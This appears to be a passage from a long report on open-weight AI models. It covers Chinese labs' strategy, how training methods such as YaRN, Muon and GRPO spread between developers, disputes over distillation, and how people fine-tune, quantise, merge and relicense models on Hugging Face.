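Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, which Luong attributes partly to a national strategy built on two feedback loops. In the first, Chinese labs publish models, others adopt and improve them, and the labs build on the improvements. In the second, factories and robotics companies use the models, which produces data nobody could collect from the web. That data improves the models, so companies use them more. Small models connect the loops because they are cheap to adapt and don't need the most advanced chips. Luong concludes that US controls on chip exports do little to slow the second loop.

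The Chinese government supports open-source AI. Local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into it. Three regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and the state also subsidises the use of models.

DeepSeek's work with Qwen shows that the first loop exists. But American companies can download the same models. Fortune reports that the US startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its model, Inkling. Chinese labs may learn faster from each other because they share a language and a labour market, but openness alone doesn't give them an exclusive advantage.

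The evidence for the second loop is weaker. Luong describes a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that the factory found AI useful, but not that its data improved anyone else's model. If a factory runs downloaded weights on its own computers, Alibaba or DeepSeek gets the data only if the factory shares it. Luong also cites a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

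Government policy also doesn't explain when companies changed course. Beijing has encouraged open AI platforms since 2017, yet Moonshot's first Kimi was closed, and Baidu kept its models closed before releasing the weights of some flagship ones. Commercial failure led Moonshot to change course. Luong notes that Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software, which gives labs another reason to look for customers abroad. Moonshot began asking hosts for money in 2026, while the government was still promoting open models.

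Stanford HAI's account fits this history better. Stanford HAI describes government support as substantial but not the only cause, and warns that the support may not continue. It also doubts whether the companies' various ways of making money from open models will work in the long term. Luong, too, leaves open whether China's labs chose openness freely or turned to it because they had too few chips. State support probably makes publishing a model cheaper, but the companies still seem to decide what to release, and on what terms, largely according to their own interests.

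### Can a company take it back?

A company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. When Meta closed Muse Spark in April 2026, developers who used Llama could keep using it, and Moonshot's stricter terms for K3 don't apply to K2. But a model that nobody updates soon falls behind, and few users could afford to pre-train a replacement, so most depend on the company for the next version, which it has no obligation to publish. Axios reports that Zuckerberg promised an independent board the power to approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and check whether releases meet them. The board could then stop Meta from releasing a model, but couldn't require it to release one.

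Companies release open models for different reasons, which gives users some protection because they can switch if one company stops. A fall in Meta's advertising income, for example, would not affect Alibaba's reasons for promoting its cloud. But some pressures affect many developers at once, especially the rising cost of training. In 2026, Moonshot began asking hosts for a share of their revenue, and Lambert says other prominent developers are using licence terms to get similar deals. If these deals don't bring in enough, developers could keep their best models for their own services, as Alibaba has tried.

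Nvidia may have the most durable reason to keep giving models away, since it profits from chip sales whether or not the models make money. But its models are not the strongest. In Meta's own comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2 on JobBench, a test of work by AI agents, compared with 61.8 for Muse Spark Open.

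## How do methods pass from one developer to another?

A developer that downloads a rival's weights gets one finished model, but if it learns how the rival trained that model, it can use the method on its own models, at any size and on any data. Companies, academics and hobbyists publish many such methods. YaRN, Muon and GRPO spread quickly among competitors, though later users often had to fix or extend them.

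### YaRN: from Reddit posts to company models

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of about 2,000 tokens and Llama 2 had about 4,000, both too short for a long report. Training on longer texts from the start takes a lot of computation, so users looked for ways to extend the window after training.

Both generations of Llama track word order with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021. RoPE works like a set of clock hands that turn with each token, some quickly and others very slowly. The model uses the difference in the hands' angles to determine how far apart two tokens are. The slowest hand in Llama 2 needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn, so it covers only a thirteenth of the dial in a training text of 4,000 tokens. On a longer text, it reaches angles that never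 occurred in training, and the output becomes incoherent.

In mid-2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and a group of researchers separately proposed extending the length of text a model can handle by slowing all the rotations that encode word positions by the same factor. This keeps the slow rotations within their usual range, but makes the fast ones, which the model uses to tell neighbouring words apart, less precise. Models began to fail when the length was extended more than about eightfold. Bowen Peng, posting on Reddit as bloc97, suggested slowing the fast rotations less than the slow ones. Days later Jeffrey Quesnelle, as emozilla, posted a version that adjusts the slowing as the text grows. Peng then sent a more precise rule to Quesnelle's code repository as a pull request.

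Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, wrote up these ideas and added to them. Peng and Quesnelle were at Nous Research by then, and their two co-authors were a member of EleutherAI and Enrico Shippole, who listed no affiliation. For each hand, the method calculates

r = L / λ

where L is the context window in training and λ is the number of tokens in a full turn. If r is above 32, the hand turns many times within the window, and YaRN leaves it alone. If r is below 1, YaRN slows the hand by the full stretch factor, s. In between, it blends the two. YaRN also makes the model concentrate more sharply on the most relevant tokens, by an amount that grows with s.

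Extending the smaller Llama 2 model from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens took 384 chip-hours, which would cost less than $800 at $2 an hour. The paper reports slightly lower scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with the smaller model falling from 43.8 to 41.7 and the larger one from 55.8 to 51.9, although its conclusion says the method has "no downsides".

Companies were using these ideas before the YaRN paper came out. Alibaba's Qwen 7B used Quesnelle's version, and Meta's Code Llama used what Peng and colleagues identify as Peng's first method, under another name. That doesn't prove Meta took it from Reddit, since people working on the same problem often reach the same answer. The source is clearer in later cases, because the technical reports on DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss both name YaRN as the method used.

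### Muon: from a speed contest to a trillion weights

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. For years the usual choice was AdamW, which sets the step size separately for each weight. Another optimiser, Muon, came out of a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. In October 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan used it to cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Entrants published their code, so anyone with the same chips could check a record in under an hour.

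Muon treats each layer's weights as a grid, or matrix. An update to a matrix usually has a few strong directions that drown out many weak ones, and Muon makes them all about equally strong. In the simplest case, it does this:

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Update before Muon | 10 | 0.1 |
| Update after Muon | 1 | 1 |

The model can then learn from patterns that would otherwise have had almost no effect. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

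A method that wins a contest with a small model may not work on a large one. Su, one of the inventors of RoPE, wrote a blog post about Muon in 2024 and then co-wrote Moonshot's paper on scaling it up. *Muon* (2025) cites both. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's two main changes were to add weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights so that they don't grow too large, and to adjust the size of the updates for different parts of the model. Moonshot used this version of Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and published the model with intermediate checkpoints. It reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same loss.

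Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. At larger sizes, some of the numbers that determine which tokens a model attends to had grown uncontrollably. Moonshot added a step that shrinks the weights that produce these numbers whenever the numbers pass a limit, and described it in its technical report.

Other groups have tested Muon too. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared it with AdamW on two of Nvidia's Nemotron designs. Muon did at least as well overall, though one component trained better with AdamW. Muon also improved when the model processed more text per step, while AdamW did not. These runs used up to about 5 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what Covenant-72B took, so the size of Muon's advantage at the frontier is still uncertain.

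A developer can read about Muon for free but still needs good engineers to make it run fast on thousands of chips. *Dion* (2025) discusses an estimate that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation needed to train a model with 405 billion weights. The estimate assumes that no chip repeats another's work, but the software of the time could not avoid such repetition. People who adapt existing models may also gain little from Muon. In Moonshot's tests, it did no better than AdamW at fine-tuning a public model.

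### GRPO and the people who repaired it

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, because a correct answer to a very hard question deserves more reinforcement than a correct answer to an easy one. The standard method, PPO, gets this baseline by training a second model, called a critic, to predict how well the first will do. The critic is often as large as the first model.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which needs no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets an "advantage", a score relative to the rest of the group:

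advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers, and a program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
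| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first row, the one right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73. Training makes each token of that answer more likely and each token of the other three less likely. In the last row, all the answers are equally good, so the model learns nothing. GRPO also limits how far the model can move in one step. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dropping the critic reduces the copies of the model's weights kept in memory from three to two, though GRPO usually needs more answers per question.

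GRPO became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek used it to train R1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of the method, but not the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face began a public attempt to reproduce R1. Researchers at Meta soon used GRPO in SWE-RL, which rewarded a model for fixing bugs the way human programmers had. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41.0% of the problems on a standard bug-fixing test, the best result at the time for a medium-sized model.

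Outsiders also found faults in GRPO. In March 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues in Singapore identified two in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. First, GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. This encourages the model to ramble when it is wrong. It may explain part of the growth in the length of R1's answers, which some people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Second, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions.

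The same month, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, another repair to GRPO. Among other changes, it discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and generates replacements. On a mathematics competition, the team's model scored 30 when trained with plain GRPO and 50 with DAPO. DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model. The gap between 30 and 47 suggests that DeepSeek's report left out important details, as the team complained. The team published its code and data.

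More than a year later, researchers were still working out how these versions relate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three as ways of handling the group's standard deviation. By November 2025, the American nonprofit Ai2 had already trained Olmo 3 with a form of GRPO that included several of the corrections, among them leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The original method came from a Chinese company, and the corrections came from Singapore and from one of that company's Chinese rivals.

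### Preprints, code and people

AI researchers usually post papers online as preprints, without waiting for peer review, which can take months. Companies publish technical reports alongside their models. The Muon optimizer first appeared in public code and a blog post. Readers often judge such work by trying it, which is quicker but favours methods that take little time or compute to try.

Released code fills in details that a paper leaves out, but it can also spread mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that popular open-source implementations of PPO had the same length problem as GRPO, although PPO's published formula did not. Shared tests help strangers compare results, as the speed contest did for Muon.

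Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which promising ideas failed and what to check when a training run goes wrong. Jordan, for example, joined OpenAI after publishing Muon. Microsoft could already download everything Ai2 had released, so when former Ai2 researchers with years of experience on Olmo joined, it mainly gained their judgement.

### What developers keep to themselves

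Even in open releases, developers usually guard details about their data most closely: which sources they used, how they filtered them, and in what proportions they mixed them. Companies are even less likely to describe failed runs, although doing so could save others a lot of money. DeepSeek's report on R1 was unusual in including a short section on two approaches that didn't work. Marin publishes its failures as a matter of policy.

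Leading laboratories seem to publish less about their methods than they once did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of its training data, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The average score in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from changes to the questions and the companies covered.

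A November 2026 review by the evaluator METR shows how sensitive this information has become. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Laboratories have recently become more open about their results. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic responded in December with its own figures. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities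 for pacing the frontier* that laboratories "rarely share this kind of data".

The same day, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he acknowledged that saying so put the company at a competitive disadvantage. These disclosures help outsiders judge how fast AI is improving, but a rival can't learn from them how to train a better model.

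### How much are better methods worth?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines results from many tests into one scale of capability and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that learned nothing new for a year would need about six times as much computing to match the results of one that kept up.

Multiplying this sixfold gain by Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute gives 30-fold growth in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, slightly over half of that growth comes from better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

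Those three judgements rest on different definitions, so their differences shouldn't be taken too seriously. "Algorithmic progress" often means any improvement that extra computing doesn't explain. It can include better training data, which developers guard most closely, and sometimes data from a rival's model. Nobody has measured what share of this progress comes from published methods. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its unpublished methods give it some advantage, but outsiders can't check this.

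Published methods are also worth more to some readers than to others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A university group that tested it at the smaller size would see almost no benefit and might drop the idea. Muon avoided this problem because its benefit showed up in half-hour runs on hardware that anyone could afford to rent. Contests between small models will miss methods that help only in large runs, and the companies that can find those methods have the strongest reasons to keep them secret.

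### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a model whose makers publish nothing about it. In distillation, the developer sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. This gives it examples of good work, sometimes with step-by-step reasoning, but not the weights, training data or design. The developer can also have the stronger model write new tasks, or grade the weaker model's answers during reinforcement learning.

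Developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many open-weight licences let anyone distil the models they cover. The dispute is over distilling closed models against their owners' terms, especially through false accounts.

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that others had tried to distil their models, and Lawfare reports that Google described one attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic made the most detailed accusations, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese developers had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that they had mostly targeted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic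 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The accusations grew over the year. In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to ThePrint. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information. The same month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

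Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest claim in a joint advisory that September. They named six companies, adding StepFun, Z.AI and Alibaba to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) report that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions about an earlier accusation. They quote Tian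 Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the complaints an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. American companies trained their models on the work of millions of people without asking, and Thinking Machines used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to generate some of its training data. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. Saying that everyone distils also doesn't answer the accusation of using thousands of fake accounts.

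### How much did distillation contribute?

Large-scale distillation probably took place. Several companies reported it separately, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers through technical records. Anthropic has not published those records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the accused companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, a policy it says the findings reinforce.

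The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much harder to support. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation contributed, partly because the resellers that provided access mixed in requests from unrelated customers. Even so, a small amount of good data can matter in post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges would be a negligible share of the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but they are nearly as many as the messages in OpenAssistant, a dataset used for post-training.

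The agencies' account also has an error in its dates. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of the named Claude models came out after R1's release in January 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, after the period ended. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, which could explain some of the list but not all. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose licence allows distillation.

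ByteDance offers a partial comparison, because its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If that is right, distillation gives an advantage, but a Chinese company can also build capable models without it. Training the same model with and without the disputed data would be a better test, but nobody has published one. Distillation also can't account for Moonshot's work on Muon or for GRPO, which American developers copied.

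### Defences against distillation

Anthropic says it has built systems to detect suspicious usage patterns and coordinated accounts. It shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies, and has tightened identity checks on the kinds of account distillers most often exploited. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend similar monitoring and suggest that companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios expects developers who depend on distillation to struggle as such defences improve.

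These defences can also affect honest users. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts belonging to educational users, security researchers and startups. A customer mistaken for a distiller could get worse answers without knowing it. Someone testing a model for bias may send thousands of nearly identical questions, a pattern Anthropic also looks for. If the company altered the answers, the study's results would be wrong.

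## What do other people do to a model after its release?

People who download an open-weight model can change its weights, while distillers have only a closed model's answers to work with. They may want the open-weight model to write better Thai, fit on a laptop or run on another company's chips, and many upload the result for others. The Hub held more than three million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Hundreds of thousands of them are altered copies of other models.

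### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The most thorough way to change a model is full fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples and lets every weight change. It needs far less text than pre-training, but much more memory than running the model. A common set-up with the AdamW optimiser stores about 16 bytes for each weight: two versions of the weight, its gradient, and two running averages used to set the size of its updates. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes, plus the memory used to process the training text, while one H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes.

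Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, avoids most of this cost. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is

W' = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The person doing the training chooses r, the rank. With r at 16, the numbers to train are:

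- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- LoRA: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072

LoRA trains one number for every 128 in the full matrix, and it needs gradients and running averages only for the numbers it trains. The matrix B starts as all zeros, so the product BA is also zero, and training begins from exactly the model the developer released.

The correction BA has the same dimensions as W, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows of A, so LoRA can't make every change that full fine-tuning can. It usually works well for teaching a model a style, a format or a narrow task, but is less reliable for teaching it a lot of new material.

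After training, the developer can add BA to W permanently, or publish A and B on their own as an "adapter". At 16 bits per number, the adapter for this matrix takes 262 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix itself. An adapter works only with the particular model it was trained to modify, but a company can keep one copy of a large model and switch between dozens of adapters for different customers.

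### Quantisation

Developers have usually released weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes the whole number 2, which the software later reads back as 0.2. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

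Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 1,632 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 408 gigabytes, or about 459 with the scales. The table shows the smallest number of H100 chips that could hold each model, not counting the scales.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| A small model, 8 billion weights | 16 GB (1 chip) | 4 GB (1 chip) |
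| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | 1,632 GB (21 chips) | 408 GB (6 chips) |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB (70 chips) | 1,400 GB (18 chips) |

These chips usually come in servers of eight. Running Muse Spark Open at 16 bits takes three servers, which cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. At 4 bits it fits on one server, which costs $16 an hour, with room left for the text it is working on. A university department or a medium-sized company could afford that. A hobbyist with a gaming card still couldn't run it, since the 4-bit version would fill 13 cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. The small model at 4 bits fits on an ordinary laptop.

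Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits usually makes it only slightly less accurate, but the loss grows quickly below that. Some developers now do the rounding themselves, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss with most of its weights at about 4 bits.

People also combine the two methods. In QLoRA, published in 2023, the original weights stay at 4 bits while a LoRA adapter trains at higher precision on top. This reduces memory use enough to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single chip with 48 gigabytes of memory.

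### Merging and conversion

Merging combines two or more models into one without any training. It generally works only if the models descend from the same base model, so that each weight plays a similar part in each. Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.10 in a version fine-tuned for mathematics and 0.96 in a version fine-tuned for Polish. The simplest merge averages the two versions, which gives 1.03. Another method adds both changes to the base, which gives 1.00 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 1.06. Merging takes so little computing that people can try many combinations and keep the best, but the merged model may not be good at both mathematics and Polish.

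Conversion rewrites a model's files for different software or hardware. For example, the program llama.cpp reads a format called GGUF, and Apple's MLX software has its own. A conversion can leave the weights unchanged, but many converters also quantise the model.

Chipmakers do a lot of this work. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's summary of Hugging Face's summer report. Many of these models are versions tuned for the companies' own chips.

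### Family trees on the Hub

People can alter a model that someone else has already altered, so models form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these trees across 1.86 million models on the Hub. It traced links through tags that uploaders can add to an adapted model to name its parent and the kind of change. It did not compare weights, so a model whose uploader left out the tag looks unrelated to its parent. It also counted different sizes of the same developer's model as separate families.

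IBM's Granite 3.1 had a fairly small family of 147 models over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from the original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of these, both fine-tuned, were adapted further. People seldom build on quantised versions of other models either, and merges are much rarer than other kinds of derivative. Many family trees are broad and shallow because most people adapt the original model directly, though a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models adapted at least twice received 7% of downloads.

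Laufer and colleagues borrow ideas from evolutionary biology and treat a model's tags as its DNA. If developers changed things at random, two models fine-tuned from the same parent would differ more from each other than from the parent. The researchers found the opposite, which suggests that developers tend to change the same things in the same direction. But tags only describe a model and, unlike DNA, don't help determine what it does. Two models may also share some tags because the same training software added them automatically.

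Derivatives list fewer languages than their parents and drift strongly towards English. These language tags are better evidence of what people want models for than of what the models can do. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English examples may list only English, even if the model can still write Hindi.

### Licences and documentation

Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that the derivative had a different licence from its parent in 15% of them, or about 48,000. Most of these changes loosened the terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the licence, and it forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots. Derivatives of Gemma models that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict uses. Other developers put MIT licences on their versions of models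 whose licences ruled out commercial use.

An uploader can't normally cancel the original developer's terms by choosing a different label, so a company that trusts the label could break a licence it has never seen. The researchers conclude that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain part of the pattern, since permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT make up over 60% of those on the Hub, and someone in a hurry may pick a familiar one. The paper's summary also simplifies the trend a little, because the licences at the "open" end of its ranking include one that forbids certain uses and another that forbids commercial use.

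Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. Models on the Hub usually have a "model card", a page that describes what the model is for, how its developer trained and tested it, and what its limits are. On average, the child's card is about half as long as the parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Hugging Face's training software can write such a card. It fills in the technical settings and puts "More information needed" under headings such as intended uses, and many developers never add anything.

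A short model card does little harm on a quantised copy that links to its parent. But if someone has fine-tuned the model on new data, the parent's card can't describe that data or show whether the earlier test results still hold. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards unintentionally. Someone choosing a fifth-generation model might have to read five cards, any of which could omit important details.

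Much of the information about training data is missing before anyone adapts the model. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Even a careful downstream developer can't document data that the original developer never described.

### How many derivatives are there?

Alibaba's Qwen has the largest family, but its reported size depends on the source and counting method. Hugging Face published figures in March, August and November 2026. Constellation Research quotes the August figure, and 凤凰网 reports the November figure. Alibaba gave its own number in a statement to Fortune (2026).

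| Source of the count | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | March 2026 | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, including every model with a Qwen tag | March 2026 | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba | August 2026 | over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face | November 2026 | over 170,000 |

Alibaba's number is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. It may include models that merely carry the Qwen tag, or copies on other sites such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. Hugging Face's narrower count is better for comparing companies because it also covers Alibaba's rivals. In August, Hugging Face counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models and about 58,000 of Meta's. The third-largest source was Unsloth, which publishes other developers' models, including many Qwen models, in quantised form or prepared for fine-tuning.

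Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tried to leave out the least meaningful copies. They counted only derivatives of about 1,500 leading language models, required more than five downloads, and excluded models merely repackaged in formats such as GGUF. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Spam still got through and caused most of a spike in Qwen's share in June 2024.

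The Hugging Face Hub gained 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. This may show, as Hugging Face argues, that Qwen has become a default choice for developers, not just something they try after each launch. But the number of derivatives is becoming a worse guide to how many people are involved, because an AI agent can fine-tune ten versions of a model overnight and upload them all. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, including datasets and apps as well as models. Most models on the Hub also get very few downloads.

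### American versions of Chinese models

Hugging Face's summer report also found that most models with over 100 billion weights released by American organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. A headline in 华尔街见闻 described this as American models "copying homework" from China.

The headline overstates a striking finding, because the count includes quantised versions and conversions for particular chips as well as fine-tuned models. AMD alone uploaded many converted models and released no original model of that size. A chipmaker that prepares Kimi for its hardware is helping customers run it, not presenting it as its own work.

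The finding does show how few large open-weight models American developers were making from scratch. The main ones in that period were Thinking Machines' Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, and Trinity-Large from the startup Arcee AI. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo came out later in the year. In the spring, anyone in the United States who wanted to adapt a very large model had mostly Chinese ones to choose from.

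### Is this collaboration?

Someone who uploads a 4-bit version of Kimi is collaborating under Linåker and colleagues' definition, and thousands of people may find that version useful. But in open-source software, people also expect useful changes to return to the main project, and much less seems to return to model developers.

Part of the reason is technical. If a programmer fixes a fault in Linux, the maintainers can merge the fix and everyone gets it in the next version. If a Polish group fine-tunes Qwen, Alibaba can't safely add the group's changes to its own weights, because they might make the model worse at something else. The next generation of Qwen may also come from a new pre-training run, in which case it wouldn't include the group's changes. An adapter trained for the old model is generally no use on its successor, so the group has to train another.

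Interest in a model tends to be brief. Linåker and colleagues cite research by Choksi and colleagues which found that developers on the Hub behave like nomads, crowding around a new model and then leaving for a newer one. Hugging Face, citing the same work, says engagement peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Most people in the discussions are users asking for documentation, help or wider access, and few offer improvements. The ten largest model families that Laufer and colleagues mapped also grew quickly for a while and then slowed.

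People may keep using a model even when there is little activity on its page. A hospital, for example, could run the same model for two years without posting anything. Older models can also keep attracting developers. Lambert and Brand found that Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, ten months after Llama 4's poor reception. It is also unclear why people switch to other models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run open models, notes that there has been little research on why users choose the models they do.

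Castaño and colleagues found that when people do update a model's repository, they mostly try to improve the model's performance and seldom fix faults. This isn't necessarily neglect, because the distinction between improving and fixing comes from software and fits models poorly. If a model makes grammatical mistakes in Polish, for example, fine-tuning it on Polish text does both.

Companies hope to benefit from other people's use of their models. Zuckerberg once said that the more people use Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better." Users can report problems on the Hub, GitHub, Reddit or a project's chat server, and developers sometimes act on what they find there. Alibaba, for example, acted on Jeffrey Quesnelle's Reddit post about longer context windows.

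Outsiders have also fixed errors in the public software for running and training models. In March 2024, two weeks after Google released the first Gemma models, Unsloth's founders reported eight errors in the software for Gemma. One error rounded the positions of words so coarsely that neighbouring words in a long text could end up with the same position. Hugging Face accepted a fix into its Transformers library, so other people who used Gemma through that library got it.

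Datasets are even easier to reuse than fixes. In 2024, Ai2 built a set of models called Tülu 3 on Llama, using post-training data that included examples from OpenAssistant and Aya. Volunteers had written those examples while working on other models, one of which was already obsolete.

In all three cases, the developers took a method, some code or a set of examples, which they could inspect and use in a different model. Someone who has fine-tuned a model and wants to help its developer should therefore publish the training data and code along with the weights. Most derivatives come with a short model card but no training data or code.

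## Who checks an open-weight model for safety, and when?

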